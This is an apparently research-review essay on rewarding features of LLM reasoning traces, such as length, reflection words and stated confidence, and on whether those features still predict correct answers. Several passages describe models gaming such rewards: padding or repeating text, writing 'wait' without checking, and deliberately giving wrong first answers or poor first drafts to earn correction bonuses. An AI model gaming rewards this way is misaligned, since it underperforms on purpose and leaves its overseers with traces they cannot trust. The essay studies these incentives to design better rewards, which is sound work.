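*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes as a general rule that, under enough pressure, a system tends to satisfy a reward instead of the true objective if the reward is learnable and easier to satisfy. Rewards based on trace features differ widely in how easy they are to satisfy.

Writing "wait" takes one token, and models already write it and then repeat the same answer, so they could earn a reward for the word without learning any new skill. Lists of words with a clearer meaning aren't much safer. To build its list of verification words, *SELFDOUBT* asked four models for words that speakers use while actively testing an answer, and kept those that most of the models agreed on. The list includes "check" and "verifying", but a model can write either without checking anything.

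Making a trace longer is about as easy, since any filler adds length. Making it shorter is easy on simple questions, where the model can skip its rechecks and still give the same answer. On hard questions it can still stop early and guess, but it then gets fewer answers right. Also rewarding correct answers would therefore limit this kind of faking, but not padding.

The failed-step fraction is harder to fake because a labeller has to judge whether each attempt failed. But a model can lower it by adding steps that succeed. In the earlier example about seating five people, adding 12 trivial but valid steps would reduce the fraction from 0.375 to 0.15. The model could also abandon an approach without saying so, or search internally and write out only the approach that worked. The labeller would then see fewer failures, and the trace would reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

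A model can learn to make mistakes on purpose when training rewards it for correcting them. This can happen even when the reward is for a real change of answer, which seems the safest feature to reward because a program can compare the first candidate answer with the final one. If the program also has the answer key, it can reward only changes from wrong to right, so the model has to solve the problem to get the reward. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, tested a reward of 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and 0.75 for two right answers. Under this scheme, a model that can solve a problem gets a third more reward by giving a wrong answer first. After about 200 training steps, their model was reasoning correctly, stating a wrong answer anyway and then making a trivial correction. *MM-ReCoder* (2026)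 reports that even a small bonus for self-correction led a model that writes code for charts to produce very poor first attempts on purpose.

A different reward can remove this incentive to plant errors. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) had a model answer a question, argue against its answer, judge whether that argument was right, and answer again. They rewarded a right first answer as well as a right judgment and a right final answer. With their weights, a model that judges correctly and finishes with the right answer earns 2.4 points if its first answer was right, and either 1.4 or 2.4 if it was wrong. Planting an error therefore never earns more than answering correctly from the start. They report that the model became better at defending right answers against wrong objections without losing accuracy on its first answers.

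### Five kinds of pressure

Developers can put pressure on a feature in several ways, and the argument applies fully to only some of them.

Reward for correct answers only is the most common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it can still change features it doesn't mention. For any feature that depends only on the text, the change in its average level T after one update is

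ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the feature in a trace and ω is the trace's new probability divided by its old one. Biologists know the general form as the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes under natural selection. If training makes traces with the feature more likely on average, the feature spreads, whether or not it helped to produce the answers.

Training only on whether answers are correct can make a feature more common without changing how well it separates right traces from wrong ones. In the worked example, suppose one update makes every right trace 10% more likely and every wrong trace 10% less likely. The share of traces with the feature rises from 45% to 46.5%, but the feature still appears in 60% of right traces and 30% of wrong ones, so its AUROC doesn't change.

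Real updates aren't that precise, because a model that learns a habit on some questions may apply it to others. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Rechecking could spread in the same way, from traces where it finds errors to traces where it only adds text.

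The argument describes training that rewards the feature itself. Giving the bonus only when the final answer is right would help less than it seems to, because a model that can't tell which traces will end correctly gets the most reward by putting the feature in all of them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that training on reasoning text may make models better at "the visible signs of reasoning" without making their computation any more visible.

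Filtering training data by the feature weakens the signal less than rewarding the feature does. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on only 817 mathematics problems with carefully chosen solutions. A summary of the work, *LIMO LessisMoreforReasoning*, describes a scoring scheme that gave 30% of the weight to length, 20% to words such as "check" and "verify", 25% to tentative words such as "perhaps", and 25% to connectives such as "therefore". Training a model to imitate such traces doesn't push it to check more than they do, or to find exploits as a reward would. But the model may copy the wording on every problem, including those it gets wrong, which would also weaken the signal.

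Using the feature to select among a model's answers doesn't change the model. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) separates this use of rewards from their use in training. The model generates traces as before, so the feature keeps its AUROC however often a developer selects with it. Selecting from too many samples is still risky, because some will score well only through the verifier's mistakes. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier picked the best of a growing number of samples. The true quality of its choices peaked near 512 samples and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the choices of a verifier that ran the outputs kept improving, to 0.83. If the developer later trains on the selected traces, the feature becomes a filter on training data.

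The remaining kind rewards confidence that matches correctness. Like a reward for hedging, it puts direct pressure on a signal, but the model can't get the full reward by giving the same signal in every trace.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a penalty that depends on a stated confidence and on whether the answer was right. It is proper if a model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract one such penalty, the Brier score, from the usual reward for correctness:

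R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so reporting confidence honestly always maximizes the average reward for a given answer. The first term grows with p, so giving the answer most likely to be right also increases the average reward. The table shows the average reward for a likely answer and an unlikely one.

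| Stated confidence | Answer with a 70% chance of being right | Answer with a 30% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| 95% | 0.43 | −0.33 |

Writing "95%" after every answer is like putting a rewarded feature in every trace, but here it lowers the reward, especially on the weaker answers. The model earns the most by stating high confidence where it is likely to be right and low confidence elsewhere. The premise about faking fails because a model could fake this pattern only if it could already distinguish the answers that were likely to be right, and that is the information a reader wants.

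A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it doesn't discourage overconfidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training will produce overconfident models for this reason. In experiments by Damani and colleagues on questions that require combining several facts, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 after training for correctness alone and 0.69 after training with the Brier term.

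Some proper scoring rules fail in this combination. The logarithmic score imposes an unbounded penalty, −ln q when the model is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. With the Brier score, the honest answer would earn 0.09 on average, which is more than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

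However, the incentive to tell good answers from bad ones can be weak. If half of a model's answers have a 70% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance, stating those probabilities earns an average reward of 0.29. Stating 50% every time earns 0.25, but doesn't help the reader choose between answers. A model that struggles to tell the two kinds apart may learn to state about 50% every time. Calibration learned on one subject may also fail on others. Damani and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and an average of 0.21 across six other sets.

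The Brier term also applies only to a stated number, so it doesn't directly reward or penalize hedges and backtracks in the rest of the trace. The reward in *RL-ARC* (2026) uses both the confidence a model states in its reasoning and the confidence it attaches to its answer.

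## Experiments that trained models on trace features

Several research teams have directly rewarded or penalized features of a reasoning trace. They report how accuracy changed and often how the feature changed. But in their main results, none of the teams that trained on length or reflection compared right and wrong traces after training to see whether the feature still predicted correctness. That comparison is the decisive test of the argument from Goodhart's law. The experiments do show which habits each reward encouraged, and the reasons are often clear from the reward formulas.

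### Rewards for length

The simplest reward for length comes from Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*:

R = L / L_max + c,

where L is the length of the response, L_max is the size of the model's context window, and c is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, which might seem enough to protect accuracy. But if a response has a chance p of being right, its average reward is 2p − 1 + L / L_max, so a model can trade accuracy for length. A response that uses 20% of the window and is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 on average. A response that uses 90% of the window earns the same if it is right only 45% of the time.

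Responses grew more under this reward than under any other method the team tried. Fewer of them finished within the window, and accuracy suffered.

Chen and colleagues also tried to lengthen responses without a bonus, by choosing what to train on. In one version, they used only questions on which the right responses were longer on average than the wrong ones, which works against the usual link between short traces and right answers. Responses again got longer and accuracy again suffered, but the team plots only the average length of all responses, which can't show whether the link weakened.

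A more elaborate reward comes from Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. When they rewarded only right answers, traces grew until many overran the length limit and accuracy fell. To control this growth, they made the reward depend on length:

r(L) = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max)),

where r_0 is the reward for an extremely short response, r_L is the reward for one just under the limit, and L_max is the limit. In their main runs, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1 as length increased, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0.

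| Share of the length limit used | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.98 | −9.76 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 90% | 1.02 | −0.24 |
| 100% (cut off) | −10 | −10 |

The aim was for the model to think longer when it was less likely to be right. Because the two curves have the same shape, the average reward for a response with a chance p of being right simplifies to

p + u(11p − 10),

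where u falls from 1 to 0 as the response gets longer. Extra length therefore pays, as long as the response stays under the limit, unless the model is more than about 91% likely to be right. On a problem it can't solve, the model can gain almost 10 points by filling space.

The reward stabilized length and improved accuracy at first. With enough training, however, the model lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating text instead of learning to solve them, and it wrote "alternatively" less often. Yeo and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.05 for each token in a repeated run of 40 tokens, which shortened the traces and raised accuracy on the test sets. In a separate run, they let the reward for right answers increase with length, from 0 to 10. The traces grew much longer, and the model became less able to finish within the limit.

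In the main runs, the reward might even have made length a better predictor of correctness. It favors short responses when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong, so a model that can tell which of its answers are likely to be right gets more reward by keeping those responses short and making the others long. A proper scoring rule creates a similar incentive for stated confidence. Padding would then indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong, even though it adds nothing to the reasoning. To check this, the team would have to report lengths separately for right and wrong responses before and after training.

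Another of their experiments shows that a count of "alternatively" means little by itself. In reinforcement learning, the credit a token receives for a reward k tokens later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a token 500 tokens before the end receives less than 1% of the full credit. When the team lowered γ for the correctness reward from 1 to 0.99, the model gave up too early on approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer. It also wrote "alternatively" more often, whereas the word had become rarer when the model was padding its traces. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, compared with 57.8% without the discount and 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

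### Shorter traces with a minimum of reflection

A reward for brevity can remove almost all reflection on easy problems. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using a reward for correct answers and a length reward borrowed from Kimi K1.5, another reasoning model. The length reward compared responses to the same question. A correct response received 1 if it was the shortest, 0 if it was the longest, and a value in between otherwise. A wrong response could still receive up to 0.5 for being short.

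The team then made two changes. They stopped paying wrong responses for brevity, and they added a penalty for too little reflection:

R = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1).

D is the number of reflection words ("wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but") per token, with several close together counted as one. D₀.₂ is the 20th percentile of D in the training data. A response with half that density loses 0.5, and one with no reflection words loses 1. Above D₀.₂ the penalty is zero, so extra reflection words earn no bonus.

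The table gives average accuracy and length over five sets of mathematics problems, and the average number of tokens per reflection word on the easiest and hardest sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Length relative to original | Tokens per reflection word, GSM8K | Tokens per reflection word, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.4% | 100% | 105 | 85 |
| Reward for right answers only | 81.2% | 102% | 98 | 82 |
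| With the Kimi length reward | 76.9% | 57% | 814 | 99 |
| With the revised length reward and reflection penalty | 82.1% | 72% | 142 | 86 |

Under the Kimi length reward, responses to GSM8K problems averaged about 420 tokens and roughly 0.5 reflection words, compared with about 13 reflection words for the original model. Accuracy fell from the original model's 91.7% to 86.0%. With the revised rewards, accuracy was 92.7%, though responses were still a third shorter than the original model's. The two reward setups differ in both the length reward and the reflection penalty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

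Deng and colleagues also trained a small model to find where a trace first reached its answer. They cut off the rechecking after that point and used the shortened trace as an extra training example. Combining this with the revised rewards reduced length to 64% of the original, with 80.7% accuracy. The two methods partly work against each other, because cutting off rechecks discourages reflection and the penalty encourages it.

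The densities in the table also show a problem with measuring the signal after training. In the original model, reflection words were only slightly more frequent on AIME than on GSM8K, but after training with the Kimi length reward they were about eight times as frequent on AIME as on GSM8K. A trace with many reflection words was therefore much more likely than before to come from a hard competition problem, and so to be wrong. Pooling the test sets would make reflection look like a stronger sign of error than before, even if it no longer helped predict which traces on the same question were wrong.

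The reflection penalty could also remove useful information about which answers are right. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that, in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, words such as "wait" were more frequent in wrong responses than in right responses to the same question. If that was true of this model too, the least reflective traces were the most likely to be right, and the penalty makes those traces more like the rest. But with a length reward, a trace may contain few reflection words either because the model solved the problem directly or because it skipped a check that would have caught an error. The team measured reflection for each test set, not for right and wrong responses separately.

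### Bonuses for reflection

Chen and colleagues tested a direct bonus for reflection words:

R = min(A, 20) / 20 + c,

where A is the number of times the response contains "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", and c is again 1 or −1. The cap of 20 was meant to stop the model from learning only to produce the words. This was the one method among those they tried that did not noticeably harm accuracy.

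The cap may have limited the bonus's effect, which would make that result less reassuring. Deng and colleagues' original model wrote about one reflection word per 108 tokens on MATH-500, counted with a similar word list. At that rate, a response reaches 20 reflection words after about 2,200 tokens. The distilled models that Chen and colleagues measured averaged 3,300 to 3,800 tokens on similar problems when they were right, and far more when they were wrong. If the model trained with the bonus was similar, most of its responses would have earned the full bonus before training began. The team plots accuracy, length and the share of finished responses, but not the word counts that would show whether this happened.

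A bonus that nearly every trace already earns can't lower accuracy or weaken the signal much. Without the cap, the incentive to add reflection words would be much stronger. On a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, the rewards for its responses would differ only because of the number of reflection words, so training would favour more of these words whether or not they helped.

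Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, tried to pay only for reflections that help. Their method is for creative writing, which has no right answers, so they use a reference response to each prompt as a substitute. After each step of the trace, they calculate how probable the model considers the reference response. A step counts as a productive reflection if it contains a reflection word and raises that probability. The reward is

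R = tanh(n / τ),

where n is the number of productive reflections and τ controls how quickly the reward levels off. If τ were 3, three productive reflections would earn 0.76 and six would earn 0.96, so there is little to gain from a very long series.

An empty "wait" is less likely to earn this reward than to earn a plain bonus for the word. But a tiny rise in probability earns as much as a large one, so chance fluctuations can earn credit, and a fall incurs no penalty. Suppose a trace drifts away from the reference in three ordinary steps and comes back each time in a step that begins with "wait". It earns credit for three reflections, while a trace that moves steadily toward the reference and includes one productive reflection earns credit for only one, although the first trace may end no closer. This is the same incentive that led the model of Ding, Qiu and colleagues to give a wrong answer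 first and then correct it.

Jiang and colleagues limit this problem by combining the reflection reward with a second reward, which ranks the complete responses to a prompt by how probable they make the reference. The second reward therefore depends on that final probability, not on how many times the trace recovered. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on four writing tests, where higher is better.

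| Training | HelloBench, completing text | HelloBench, generating text | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Reflection reward alone | 33.7 | 46.6 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| Ranking reward alone | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

Used alone, the reflection reward improved one score substantially and another slightly, but it made the other two worse. Combining the two rewards improved all four scores, three of them only slightly. Language models graded the writing in the tests, so some of the gains may reflect the graders' preferences for a certain style. The team had designed its reward to keep such preferences out of training.

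The team rewarded only right answers on mathematics problems, but reflection could still carry over from writing to mathematics because the same model learned both. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 94.8% to 96.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 58.2% to 56.8%. Counting reflections in the right and wrong MATH-500 responses, before and after training, would show whether rewarding reflection in writing changes how well it predicts correct answers in mathematics.

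### Features that spread without a reward

A developer can avoid rewarding backtracks and hedges and still make them more common. Salimi and colleagues gave equal weight to three qualities when they trained models to choose between explanations:

R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3.

A judge model scores coverage, the share of the evidence explained, and direction, a 0-to-1 score for reasoning from evidence to explanation. The team chose these two trace features partly because it considered them harder to game through wordiness and hedging than the others it examined.

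Under these weights, a wrong answer with full marks for coverage and direction earns more (0.67) than a right answer with no marks for either (0.33). Even so, accuracy across four models and 11 new tasks was on average 2.7 points higher than after training on correctness alone. Learning to address the evidence therefore seems to have helped the models find right answers on these tasks.

Hedging and backtracking also rose, although neither earned any reward. In the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, the judge's average score for expressions of uncertainty was 0.87 before training, 0.92 after training on correctness alone and 1.37 after training with all three terms. The backtracking score was 0.93 after training on correctness alone and 1.09 after training with all three terms. A typical trace contained more hedges after this training, so anyone who had learned to interpret hedges in the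 original model's traces would have to relearn how to read them.

The team takes the extra hedging as a sign that the model had learned to acknowledge uncertainty. But the averages don't show whether the extra hedges were concentrated in the traces most likely to be wrong. The team acknowledges that the evaluation may be circular, because a judge model scored the traces both during training and in the final evaluation.

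### Credit for each change of answer

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called DASH, which follows the candidate answers in a trace and rewards the text that leads to correct ones, instead of rewarding particular words.

One study began with a search for signs of unproductive reasoning in traces from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia. Phrases that signal a change of strategy, such as "alternatively" or "dead end", were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common per trace in wrong traces as in right ones, but wrong traces were also longer. Per 100 words, hedging was about equally common in both. The clearest difference between traces of similar length was how often the model recalculated numbers it had already found. In the shortest fifth of traces, it did so 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 times in right ones. These comparisons pool 30 AIME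 problems, so differences in problem difficulty could explain part of the gap.

The team did not train the model against any of these signs. They used the signs only to evaluate it, and based the training on candidate answers. A program finds statements such as "the answer is 40" and divides the trace at each one. Each token between two candidate answers then receives

- +|A| · d if the later candidate is right
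- −|A| · w if the later candidate is wrong

where A is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole trace. The factor d shrinks each time the model confirms the same right answer again, which discourages endless rechecking. The factor w grows from 1 to a maximum of 3 over a passage that leads to a wrong answer.

If a model finds the right answer, 40, confirms it, and then reasons further and changes its answer to 46, ordinary GRPO penalizes the entire trace, including the reasoning that solved the problem. DASH gives weak positive credit to the text before the first "40", rewards the confirmation, and penalizes only the passage that leads to 46. It also gives the whole trace partial credit for reaching the right answer, and this credit shrinks the longer the model continues after abandoning that answer.

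The table compares DASH with other ways of training Nemotron-4B. Dr. GRPO is the variant of GRPO that does not divide by response length. The brevity bonus gives each correct response up to 0.2 in extra reward, with less for responses longer than the shortest correct one.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
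| GRPO with brevity bonus | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

DASH raised the average by 0.5 points when added to GRPO and by 1.3 when added to Dr. GRPO. It also improved two other models, by 1.5 and 4.1 points. The paper's conclusion states that DASH has the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but its own results show Dr. GRPO 2.8 points ahead there. The paper also reports that models abandon right answers most often on AIME 2025, so DASH should have helped most there.

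Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO made some signs of unproductive reasoning less common than with Dr. GRPO alone, although the training didn't target them. Changes of strategy fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace and hedging fell by 14%, with almost no change in length. Phrases that point out a contradiction, such as "that can't be right", rose from 0.85 to 0.96 per trace.

Lee and colleagues interpret the rise in contradictions as productive self-checking because, they say, it accompanied better accuracy on three of the four test sets. Their figures show this for only two. On AIME 2025, contradictions rose and accuracy fell, while on Minerva Math, contradictions fell and accuracy rose. Averages over four test sets also couldn't show whether the contradictions were productive, because they might have increased mainly in wrong traces.

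The paper comes close to directly measuring the link between self-correction and correct answers. It plots how often traces that state a wrong answer still end with the right one, and this rate is often higher with DASH. Calculating a lift also requires the accuracy of traces that never state a wrong answer, which would probably change with training too.

The rate can also rise because the model opens with more mistakes that are easy to fix. DASH doesn't discourage this, because if a trace ends correctly, the text before the first candidate answer gets ordinary positive credit even if that answer was wrong. To rule this out, the team would need to check that first answers had not become less accurate.

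### Testing the signal after training

The published averages can't show whether a feature still predicts correctness. The table illustrates this with DASH's averages for changes of strategy, which are in the last column. The other numbers are hypothetical and assume that half of the traces are right.

| Changes of strategy per trace | Right traces | Wrong traces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DASH | 0.80 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
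| With DASH, if both groups fell by the same proportion | 0.48 | 1.66 | 1.07 |
| With DASH, if only wrong traces changed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| With DASH, if the link disappeared | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

In the second row, a reader could use the feature almost as before after adjusting for its lower frequency, but in the last row it would be useless.

Damani and colleagues found that stated confidence was informative after training with the Brier term. Sahoo and Shenk found that their score of how lawyerly a response looked was not informative after training. Training directly on a signal can therefore preserve or ruin it, depending on whether the reward requires the signal to differ between right and wrong answers.

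A fair test of length or reflection would compare three versions of a model: the original, one trained only for correct answers, and one also rewarded for the feature. The second is needed because ordinary reasoning training also changes how often models backtrack and hedge. The test would have to compare the versions on the same questions, since rewards such as the Kimi length reward affect responses to easy and hard questions by different amounts.

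Testing whether reflection words predict correct answers within a single problem would require little new data. Yeo and colleagues already sampled 16 responses per problem to measure accuracy on AIME, Lee and colleagues sampled 32, and Deng and colleagues sampled 8. Anyone with those responses could count the reflection words in the right and wrong ones and calculate the AUROC for each problem.
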